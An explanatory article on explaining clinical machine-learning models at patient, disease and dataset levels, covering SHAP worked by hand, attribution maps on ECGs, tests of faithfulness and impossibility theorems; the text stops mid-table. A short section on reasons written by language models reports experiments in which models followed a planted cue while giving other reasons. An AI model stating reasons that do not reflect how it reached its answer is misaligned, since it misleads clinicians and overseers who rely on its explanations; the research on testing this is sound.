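# Patient-level, disease-level and dataset-level explanations of clinical machine learning models

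## What are the patient, disease and dataset levels of explanation?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate some aspect of their health, such as the probability of a disease or the risk of dying within 30 days. The data (age, laboratory values, the pixels of an X-ray) are the inputs, and the estimate is the output. In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a person derives the rule that connects the two, using past patients for whom the answer is already known. That answer, usually a recorded diagnosis, is called the label. The rule inside a modern neural network can consist of millions of numbers, and a clinician learns nothing useful by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining what such a model does, and an explanation can cover one patient, one disease or a whole dataset.

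### A model that reads electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the body. A standard recording has twelve leads, or views of the heart: six from the limbs and six, V1 to V6, from the chest. Each heartbeat appears as a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a T wave. In left bundle branch block (LBBB), a conduction fault delays activation of the left ventricle. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) describes the dominant sign on the trace as a QRS complex that widens to at least 120 milliseconds.

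*Interpretable Deep Learning for Automatic Diagnosis of 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2020) describes a neural network trained on 6,877 ECG recordings from 11 hospitals in China. The network takes 30 seconds of signal from twelve leads, or 180,000 numbers, and outputs nine scores, one for normal rhythm and one for each of eight abnormalities. Left bundle branch block (LBBB) is one of the rarer abnormalities, with 236 recordings.

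A model can do well on the patients in its training data by fitting them closely, so researchers keep some patients back as test data. Zhang and colleagues divided their recordings into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to choose settings and tested on the last, then rotated the parts and averaged the results. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) classes this as internal validation. External validation, which uses patients from other institutions or periods, is a harder test, and Zhang and colleagues did not apply it to the ECG network in this study.

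Three measures of accuracy recur throughout the field. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag. Both change with the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

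For LBBB, the network had a sensitivity of 89%, an AUROC of 0.980 and a specificity of about 99%, calculated from the published figures. For ST elevation, a possible sign of a heart attack, sensitivity was only 50%. Accuracy, the share of recordings classified correctly, was still 97.4%, but a program that never reported ST elevation would have scored 96.8%, because only 3.2% of the recordings had it.

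### One network, three explanations

People ask for explanations mainly because none of these measures shows what a model used to reach its answers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific artifacts in the chest X-rays instead of signs of disease. Such a model can test well at the hospitals that supplied its data but fail at others.

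Most explanations of clinical models consist of attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to an output. Zhang and colleagues computed theirs with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. They obtained about 1.6 million attributions per recording, one for each combination of moment, lead and label, and used them at three levels of detail.

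A patient-level explanation explains one model output for one patient. For a patient whom the network flagged with left bundle branch block (LBBB), the researchers coloured the parts of the ECG trace with the highest attributions. This highlighted a wide QRS complex in lead V1, where a cardiologist would also look.

A disease-level explanation describes what the model typically relies on for one diagnostic label. For left bundle branch block (LBBB), summing the attributions over time and over patients gives each lead's share of the total. Leads V1 and V2 each had a share of around 0.3, compared with 0.08 if the twelve leads had equal shares.

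The dataset-level explanation also averages over all nine diagnostic labels. At this level, leads II, aVR, V1, V2, V5 and V6 mattered most, and leads III and aVL contributed little.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) distinguishes local from global attributions in its notation. A local attribution *e*(*x*) depends on the patient's data *x*, so age can have a different score for each patient, while a global attribution *e* gives age one constant score. Adding the diagnosis label *c* to this notation places the disease level between them, with *e*(*x*, *c*) for one patient and one diagnosis, *e*(*c*) for the diagnosis in general, and *e* for all patients and diagnoses together. In practice, *e* rarely depends on the model alone. If another hospital ran the same network on its own patients, the averages would shift, so "dataset-level" is a more exact term than "global".

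The disease level is ambiguous about whose attributions to include. Zhang and colleagues summed attributions over the entire dataset, which includes patients without LBBB. Wagner and colleagues, working with a different collection of ECGs, used only the 100 recordings with the strongest prediction for each diagnosis. This shows clearly the typical case as the model classifies it, but leaves out patients for whom the model's prediction was uncertain.

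Disease-level and dataset-level explanations help distinguish systematic attribution patterns from those specific to one recording. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Inspection* that a single prediction cannot show which kind a pattern is, and that finding out requires looking across many recordings.

### Rival names for the same levels

These names are not standard. Most papers use only two terms, "local" for one patient and "global" for the whole model, and they differ on where an explanation of one disease belongs. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) counts it as global, because it defines global interpretability in medical imaging as concerning the features that images of one class generally share. *Best of both worlds* (2021) uses "global" in the same way. Zhang and colleagues put both the LBBB result and the average over nine labels under "population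 level". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead calls an explanation local if it holds around one input or around a group of inputs.

An analyst can reasonably either treat the patients with left bundle branch block (LBBB) as a complete dataset and apply a dataset-level method to them, or explain each patient separately and pool the results.

Some authors give the intermediate level its own name. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, a systematic review, distinguishes individual-level, group-level and model-level explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) describes "group explanations" for sets of similar cases with the same prediction, and notes that other papers call such sets cohorts or profiles. But "cohort" is ambiguous, since *STEP-PD* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease severity, uses "cohort level" for its whole dataset.

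"Glocal", a blend of global and local, is also used inconsistently. Wagner and colleagues use it for attributions pooled over patients with a common diagnosis. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) reviews several competing uses and proposes applying the word to explanations of any chosen group of observations. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), it means finding which of the concepts inside a network were active in one particular prediction, which is a patient-level question. Readers do best to ignore all of these names and check which patients and which labels went into the average.

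### The model, the disease and the accuracy

An explanation describes a model. People easily take it for a description of the disease, or for evidence that the model is accurate.

A well-known case shows the danger of treating an explanation of a model as an explanation of the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount how a risk model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications from pneumonia. The patients with asthma in the data had done better because doctors treated them aggressively. A correct explanation of the model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to use that explanation to decide which patients can safely go home. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, make the same distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data, or the world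 behind the data.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the ECG network on one lead at a time and scored each version by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. For LBBB, the network scored 0.897 with lead I alone, 0.860 with lead V1 alone and 0.866 with all twelve leads. Yet the attributions of the twelve-lead network point to V1 and V2. They identify the leads that this network used, but other leads may carry as much or more information about the disease.

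A method such as SHAP will explain an inaccurate model as readily as an accurate one. Padmanabhan and colleagues demonstrate their methods on a heart disease dataset of 1,189 records, and they held out no test data because they only wanted to illustrate the methods. The explanations still look precise. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 and the slope of the ST segment raised it by 0.14. These two inputs were also among the most important in two quite different models, but Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that even this agreement is no sign of predictive performance.

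An explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it describes what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to the user. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, explain how an explanation can have one without the other. When a model relies on a scanner artifact, an explanation that highlights the artifact is faithful but implausible. If the explanation highlights the tumour although the model used something else, it is plausible but unfaithful, and a radiologist cannot detect the error by looking.

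Gumpfer and colleagues applied two versions of one attribution method to the same network for detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle. One version placed 4.6% of the total attribution on the ST segment, where guidelines direct cardiologists to look for this diagnosis, and the other placed 63.8% there. This difference comes entirely from the method, since the network was the same. The higher figure agrees better with the guidelines, which makes it more plausible, but the comparison does not establish which version is more faithful. Few studies test explanations at all. Durak and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies, of which 179 used explanation methods and one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

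### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

SHAP is a post-hoc method, one that researchers apply to a finished model. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. Padmanabhan and colleagues list regression, decision trees and sets of rules, and compare them to clinical scoring systems. Logistic regression, for instance, computes the log-odds of a disease as

log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ,

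where each *x* is one of the patient's values and each *b* is a fixed weight. The weights are the disease-level explanation. Multiplying a weight by the distance between the patient's value and the average value gives that input's exact contribution for this patient. No separate method comes between the model and its explanation, so the question of faithfulness hardly arises.

Readable models can be more complex than this. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier for chest X-rays that produces an attribution map for each disease and then feeds the map into a logistic regression, so the map is part of the computation. The average map for each disease, together with the regression weights, shows what the model relies on for that disease.

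Researchers disagree about whether medicine should insist on such models. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that it should, starting at the design stage. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, object that opaque models have become the norm for images and text, that they sometimes perform better (though "far from always"), and that even a readable model can be too complex to follow. Rizzo and colleagues reject the division between readable and opaque models and place all models on a continuum from easier to harder to explain. Durak and colleagues prefer a readable model wherever it performs comparably to an opaque one.

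That condition matters most, and it looks hard to meet for raw ECG signals. Zhang and colleagues compared their network with four conventional models, including logistic regression. The best of the four reached an average F1 of 0.619, while the network reached 0.813. The comparison is not quite fair to readable models, though, because the conventional models received statistical summaries of the signal rather than the measurements a cardiologist would take, such as the width of the QRS complex.

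### Who needs which level

A clinician making a decision about one patient needs the patient-level explanation first. Imrie and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because trusting a model also requires knowing how it works in general. Patients also ask about their own predictions, and often want to know what they could change to improve their predicted outcome.

Disease-level explanations suit specialist groups, such as a cardiology department that wants to check whether the LBBB score follows the accepted diagnostic criteria. They also suit researchers who hope to learn about the disease, provided the researchers remember that the explanations describe the model's behaviour rather than the disease itself.

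Hospitals choosing a product and regulators approving one have to judge the model across all the patients it will serve. Wagner and colleagues argue that patient-level attributions do not directly apply to this kind of auditing, though Imrie and colleagues think single cases can help a regulator check for odd local behaviour. For medical devices, the European Union's AI Act also puts more emphasis on the system than on single decisions. According to Durak and colleagues, the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This requirement will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028. The Act's individual right to an explanation of a specific decision does not cover medical devices.

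Developers do not always base the explanations they supply on what users need. *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records*, a review of cancer prediction, found 22 studies that addressed explanation, 13 at the level of the model and 9 at the level of the single prediction. The level of explanation was closely associated with the type of model. Ten of the 11 studies whose models used hand-made summaries of the patient's record explained the model, compared with three of the 11 whose models used the record as a sequence of events. The rest explained single predictions.

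## How is a single patient's prediction explained, and how far can it be trusted?

Patient-level explanation methods can calculate attributions in quite different ways, which is one reason two methods can disagree about the same patient. The differences are easy to see in a model small enough to work by hand.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days from two yes-or-no inputs. *L* is 1 if the patient's blood lactate is high, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen, and *A* is 1 if the patient is over 70:

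risk = 0.05 + 0.10*L* + 0.05*A* + 0.20*LA*

Half of all patients have high lactate and half are over 70, and the two are independent. The last term is an interaction that adds 0.20 only when a patient has high lactate and is over 70. Such a patient has a predicted risk of 0.40, while the mean over all patients is 0.175. The methods differ in how they explain a prediction like this one.

### Shapley values worked by hand

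SHAP takes its rule from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the inputs are the players. The method reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Since the result depends on the order, it then averages over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *d* inputs, the SHAP value is

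φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. The expected risk is 0.175 before either input is known, 0.275 if we know only that lactate is high, and 0.25 if we know only that the patient is over 70.

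| Order | Expected risk at each step | Lactate's step | Age's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.175 → 0.275 → 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.175 → 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Average (SHAP value) | | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.225, exactly the difference between the mean risk and this patient's risk. Researchers call this property completeness, and it is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

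But the SHAP values, 0.125 for lactate and 0.10 for age, do not show that the two inputs interact. Lactate's own term contributes 0.05 to its value, and age's own term contributes 0.025. The interaction supplies the other 0.15, which SHAP splits equally, 0.075 to each. If lactate were normal, this patient's predicted risk would fall by 0.30, from 0.40 to 0.10, but a clinician could easily read 0.125 as the size of that fall. For a patient under 70, the risk would fall by 0.10.

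*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes reporting an input's effect on its own, against a background of other patients, separately from its effect in the context of this patient's other values. For lactate, these effects are 0.10 and 0.15, the two steps that SHAP averages. The second is larger because age amplifies the effect of lactate. The paper's labels cover amplification as well as inputs that the context makes redundant, switches off or reverses. Across eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of the pairs of inputs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels, so SHAP values often leave out substantial information.

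Calculating the values exactly also takes too much computation when a model has many inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and an ECG has thousands of inputs, so software estimates the values from a sample of subsets. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that there is no known bound on how far the estimates from KernelSHAP, the most popular of these approximations, can be from the true values.

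### Filling in the missing inputs

A model normally needs all its inputs, so computing "the expected prediction when only lactate is known" requires choosing values for age. The marginal (or interventional) approach draws the missing values from all patients. The conditional (or observational) approach draws them only from patients who share this patient's known values. The two approaches agree in the example above because the inputs are independent.

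Marginal and conditional SHAP give different attributions when inputs are correlated. For example, a model might ignore age and predict risk as 0.05 + 0.30*L*, in a population where three quarters of patients over 70 have high lactate, compared with one quarter of the rest. For a patient over 70 with high lactate, marginal SHAP attributes 0.15 to lactate and nothing to age. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.1125 to lactate and 0.0375 to age, because age helps predict lactate.

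*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model was trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The conditional approach gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the conditional and marginal approaches should depend on the purpose. When they changed loan applicants' data in each approach's order of importance, following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

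By this argument, a clinician who wants to know why the model gave its output needs marginal values. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, compute these by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The drawback is that the calculation runs the model on impossible patients, such as one with a heart rate of 150 and a full second between beats. Training doesn't prepare the model for such patients, so its outputs for them may not be sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that clearly depends on a particular input, yet that input's marginal SHAP value is zero for every patient who could occur, because the function's values for impossible patients cancel out the effect.

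With either approach, SHAP can assign importance to inputs that are not markers of the disease. A model can use an input that has no association with the disease, such as a recording of electrical interference that it subtracts from a noisy signal. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both versions of SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. The attribution may describe the model accurately, but a clinician would find no sign of the disease in that input.

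### Maps for signals and images

For ECG traces and images, developers often use methods that draw on a neural network's internal computations. The simplest is the saliency map, which shows the gradient, or the rate at which the output changes when one pixel or one moment of the trace changes slightly. In the two-input example, the gradient is 0.30 for lactate and 0.25 for age if the inputs are treated as continuous. Gradients in large networks are often noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps.

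A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the patient's data. Integrated gradients instead start from a baseline, such as a flat ECG or a black image, and move in a straight line to the real data, adding up the gradients on the way. For input *i*, with patient data *x* and baseline *b*, the attribution is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*t*

If the baseline is a patient under 70 with normal lactate, lactate contributes 0.20 and age 0.15. These add up to 0.35, the difference between the patient's predicted risk of 0.40 and the baseline's 0.05. A different baseline would give different contributions, and for an ECG the neutral choice is far from obvious.

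GradCAM uses the deeper layers of the network. Image and ECG networks contain layers of filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern and produces a rough map of where it occurs. GradCAM weights each map by how strongly the output depends on it, adds the maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a smooth blob over part of the image or trace. The blob looks clear partly because it is coarse, since the deeper layers have far fewer positions than the original data.

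| Method | Lactate | Age | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.125 | 0.10 | Shares of the distance from the mean risk |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.30 | 0.25 | Slope of the risk at this patient |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.15 | Shares of the distance from the baseline's risk |

All of these numbers are correct for the same patient and model. They measure different things, so disagreement between methods does not by itself mean that one has failed.

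Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence too. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) used six methods to explain one ECG's prediction from a network that detects atrial fibrillation, a rhythm in which the normal P wave disappears. Four methods highlighted the P wave, and Jang and Jo conclude that the network relies on it. The other two, integrated gradients and a variant of GradCAM, highlighted different parts of the trace. Agreement among the four also counts for less than agreement among independent methods would, because the four are closely related. All of them use gradients, and one combines GradCAM with another method.

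### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's data that would have led to a different output. If the two-input model raised an alert above a risk of 0.20, a counterfactual would be "the same patient with normal lactate", whose risk is 0.10. For signals, the change has to come from a second network that generates realistic data. Jang and Jo used such a network to alter an ECG until the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The new trace had a weaker P wave and irregular intervals between beats, which a cardiologist would recognise as signs of atrial fibrillation. It also had irregular wave shapes that are not typical of the condition. The trace alone does not show which of these changes raised the predicted probability.

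Counterfactuals suit patients who want to know what they could change, but only if the change is possible. Being under 70 would also bring the example patient below the threshold, but the patient cannot change their age. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined this problem in lending. In one analysis, 22.2% of the people refused could do nothing to reverse the model's decision, so any list of important inputs would mislead them by suggesting that they could. Even when the change is possible, it may alter the prediction without improving the patient's health.

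A similar-case explanation shows the stored ECGs or images from other patients that the model represents most similarly to the new one, together with their diagnoses. In prototype-based models, this comparison is part of the prediction itself. The format is attractive because clinicians are used to reasoning from earlier cases. Its weakness is the measure of similarity. The network may represent two chest X-rays similarly because both show a tumour or because the same scanner produced them, and viewing them side by side does not show which of these is the reason.

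### Twelve methods on the same electrocardiograms

*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of attribution maps on ECGs so far. The researchers used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht, recorded between 1997 and 2020 and each reduced to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnostic classes, including atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All 90 networks were accurate, with a mean AUROC above 0.95 for every class. The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods to ECGs from held-out patients, producing over 1.5 million maps.

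They began by comparing the methods on the same network and the same ECG. A correlation of 1 means two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. Closely related methods sometimes agreed, with one pair based on integrated gradients reaching 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were low throughout. Within the GradCAM family they were mostly below 0.10, so even within one family, the map a clinician would see depends on the method chosen.

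They then compared maps from the ten networks trained for the same diagnosis. For most methods, the mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with a finer gradient map, was the least consistent, at 0.29. Even for normal rhythm, where few parts of the beat should matter, the average correlation was only 0.57.

Arends and colleagues count this against the methods, but their argument seems too strong. They appeal to a principle proposed by the inventors of integrated gradients, summarised in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions. But ten networks can have similar accuracy without having equal outputs for all inputs. They may use the ECG differently, in which case a faithful method ought to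 give different maps.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Its computer-checked proof shows that equally good models can rank strongly correlated inputs in opposite orders. The theorem concerns an input's importance across a whole model, but neighbouring moments of an ECG are strongly correlated too. Retraining therefore cannot show whether a particular map is faithful, though it does show that a map from one network is a poor guide to the disease, since another equally accurate network would have given a different one.

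Randomising the weights is a cleaner test of faithfulness. The researchers replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that describes what the network learned should then stop resembling the original map. For most methods, the correlation between the new and original maps fell close to zero. It did not for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (another gradient method), even after the whole network was random. Those maps must partly reflect something other than what the network had learned, probably the shape of the heartbeat.

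Finally, they replaced the parts of each ECG that a method had marked as most important with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours, 1% at a time up to 30%. If the method had found what the network uses, accuracy should fall sharply. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 (no better than guessing) with SmoothGrad, to about 0.65 with saliency, DeepLiftSHAP and gradient-times-input, and to about 0.75 with most others. With GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the network could do nearly as well without the regions that GradCAM had highlighted. Some of these falls may have occurred because the networks had never seen such altered traces in training, but that would not explain the large differences between methods.

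No method did best on every test. SmoothGrad was the most consistent and the best at finding the parts of the trace that mattered, but its maps still partly resembled the originals after the network's weights were randomised. GradCAM's maps lost that resemblance, as they should, but GradCAM did worst in the test that damaged the marked regions. The randomisation test used only one network and one diagnosis. A developer who wants to use any of these maps would have to run such tests on the particular model and task.

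Even a faithful attribution map may not identify the feature the network used. If the map highlights the T wave, the network may be using the wave's height, its shape or the time since the QRS complex. Arends and colleagues therefore place attribution maps at the lowest useful level of a six-step scale of explanation. They rank above a bare prediction but below methods that show how a change to the ECG would alter the output or that name the relevant feature.

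### The impossibility theorems

Better software may improve some of these results, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that no software can remove. The theorems apply to attribution methods that satisfy completeness, as defined above, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

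A model with one input shows the problem with these properties. Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone. Both give a patient with a level of 4 a risk of 0.40, and both have a mean risk of 0.175. Completeness then forces the SHAP value of lactate to be 0.225 in both. But as lactate drops from 4 to 3, the risk may fall in one model and rise in the other, where it falls only at lower levels. The SHAP value depends only on the prediction and the mean, so it doesn't show whether a slightly lower lactate level would raise or lower this patient's predicted risk. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

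Bilodeau and colleagues treat a user's reading of an attribution as a diagnostic test, which might be used to judge whether a slightly lower lactate would lower the predicted risk. In the worst case over the models in the class, the test's sensitivity and specificity add up to no more than 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The same limit applies when attributions are used to detect whether a model relies on a spurious input or to advise people on how to change their outcome.

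The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that SHAP is misleading for most models hospitals use, whose risk curves may well be smooth and rise steadily. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise the theorems as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible.

The theorems do not apply in several cases. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so an attribution reveals it. The plain gradient is not complete, and by definition it gives the correct direction for very small changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, so the theorems do not cover it, although that alone is no evidence that it works.

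The most practical way to find out how a different input value would change a prediction is to run the model again with that value. In the two-input model, a clinician can set lactate to normal and see that the prediction becomes 0.10. This directly gives the number people try to guess from the SHAP value, and it takes a fraction of a second for a model with a few dozen laboratory values.

### When an explanation is informative

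*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) gives conditions under which explanations carry information. The hypothetical user knows what kind of model is in use and has seen one prediction. Many models of that kind would give the same prediction, and fewer would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other patients.

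By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP value depends only on the mean prediction and on the model's outputs for patients, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact value with this patient. A sufficiently deep tree can give any other finite group of patients any predictions without changing those outputs. If the user knows that the tree's depth is limited, the SHAP values do restrict what it can predict, because the tree has a limited number of branches.

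The same pattern holds for other methods. Gradients are informative if the slope cannot change too abruptly. For complex models, a counterfactual is informative only if it is guaranteed to be the closest possible one. Practical software searches by trial and error, so it cannot guarantee this. Collecting explanations for many patients does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

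This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty, but it is also very low, because an explanation passes if there is any chance that it excludes even one combination of predictions for a random group of other patients. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but far from sufficient, and they see no great problem with using uninformative explanations to find bugs. For clinical use, their results suggest that a developer should supply, along with the explanation, evidence about how smooth or simple the model is.

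Other positive results also come from changing the kind of explanation the user receives. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail for some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. For an ECG, this would mean scoring the QRS complex as a whole. Caraker and colleagues show that averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking of inputs stable, but reports interchangeable inputs as ties. The average also does not describe the specific model that produced the patient's prediction.

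*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. Attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) but did not detectably track their direction. This is a single experiment outside medicine, but the impossibility theorems also cast doubt on whether attributions get the direction right, and direction matters to a clinician who wants to know whether a finding raised or lowered the risk.

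### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can explain a prediction in sentences, for example that the patient is at high risk "because lactate is elevated". This kind of explanation has the weakest formal connection to the computation, although it looks the most natural. The sentences are a further output of the model, and training rewards text that people find convincing without requiring it to match the calculation that produced the risk estimate. A model can miss a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and still write a fluent description of the image.

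If the model writes its reasons after its answer, they cannot have influenced that answer. If it writes them first, the answer can depend on them, and researchers can test whether it does by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also plant a cue in the input, such as a note that a senior doctor suspects sepsis. Experiments of this kind have repeatedly found models that follow the cue but give other reasons for their answer. Written reasons can still be useful, because a clinician can check whether they are medically sound and fit the patient's record. Checking whether they describe how the model reached its answer requires changing an input they cite, such as the lactate value, and running the model again.

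## How are many patients' explanations combined into a picture of one disease?

Most disease-level explanations are averages of patient-level ones. Averaging is easy for a table of laboratory values, because lactate, for example, is in the same column for every patient. ECGs and brain scans have no such columns. ECG recordings start at arbitrary points in the heartbeat and hearts beat at different rates, so the 800th millisecond may fall in one patient's P wave and another's T wave. Heads differ in size and position, so the same pixel may show the hippocampus in one scan and the fluid beside it in another. Averaging the raw patient-level maps would blur different waves or structures together, so researchers align the maps first.

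Zhang and colleagues' lead totals need no alignment, but they discard timing, so they cannot show whether lead V1 matters because of its QRS complex or its T wave. The totals also add SHAP values with their signs kept, so a lead whose QRS complex contributes +0.5 and whose T wave contributes −0.5 would get a total of zero, the same as a lead that had no effect on the network's output.

### Aligning heartbeats

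Wagner and colleagues kept the timing. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, to train two networks to predict 23 diagnostic labels from 2.5 seconds of signal. The networks were LeNet, which has three layers of filters, and XResNet, which is much deeper. Their mean AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.925 and 0.929.

To choose an attribution method, Wagner and colleagues trained further networks to estimate the height of the P wave, the T wave or the R peak (the top of the QRS complex), because a good map should then mark the wave being measured. They tested saliency, integrated gradients, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. All of these except saliency tended to mark the R peak even when the network was estimating a different wave. According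 to the paper's text, saliency marked the right wave in all six experiments, but according to a figure caption, all four methods favoured the QRS complex. Wagner and colleagues chose saliency. Arends and colleagues found that saliency maps partly persist when the network's weights are randomised.

The alignment has four steps:

1. A separate network estimates, for every moment in every lead, the probability that it belongs to each of 24 segments. Twelve of these are points, such as the R peak, and twelve are the stretches between points.
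2. Software uses these probabilities in leads V1 to V4 to find the R peaks, which must be at least 0.3 seconds apart.
3. It cuts out the signal and the saliency map from 300 milliseconds before each R peak to 500 milliseconds after it, which gives 80 time points in each lead.
4. It combines the beats within each recording, and then the recordings of different patients.

This aligns the beats exactly at the R peak but less well further from it, because the T wave comes sooner when the heart beats fast. A P wave that begins more than 300 milliseconds before the R peak falls outside the window. This can happen in atrioventricular (AV) block, a delay in conduction between the upper and lower chambers of the heart.

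A second version aligns by segment instead. For lead *l* and segment *k*, the score is

*m*(*l*, *k*) = Σₜ *a*(*t*, *l*) *s*(*t*, *l*, *k*) / Σₜ *s*(*t*, *l*, *k*)

where *a*(*t*, *l*) is the attribution at time *t* and *s*(*t*, *l*, *k*) is the probability that this moment belongs to segment *k*. Suppose three neighbouring moments have attributions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 of being the R peak. The R peak's score is then 0.02 + 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.54. Every ECG becomes a table of 12 × 24 = 288 numbers, whatever the heart rate.

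The formula divides by segment length, so a brief peak can outrank a long ST segment that has more total attribution. The scores also depend on the segmentation, which matched the reference labels at 75% of moments. It was right for 82% of the moments it marked as R peaks, but for only 15% of those it marked as the start of the P wave.

Neither version can show anything that varies from beat to beat, such as the irregular intervals of atrial fibrillation.

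### What the average heartbeats showed

Wagner and colleagues compared the average maps with the rules that cardiologists use. Some of these rules concern the Q wave, a dip before the R peak, and the S wave, a dip after it. A QS complex is a single dip with no R peak.

| Diagnosis | Cardiologists' rule | Where attribution was highest | Departure from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | Height of R in V5 plus depth of S in V1 above 3.5 millivolts | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 | Little attribution to the S wave |
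| Left bundle branch block (LBBB) | QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide, with a deep dip in V1 | R peak in V1, then the late P wave and the stretches on either side of the QRS complex | The P wave is not in the rule, and the map cannot show width |
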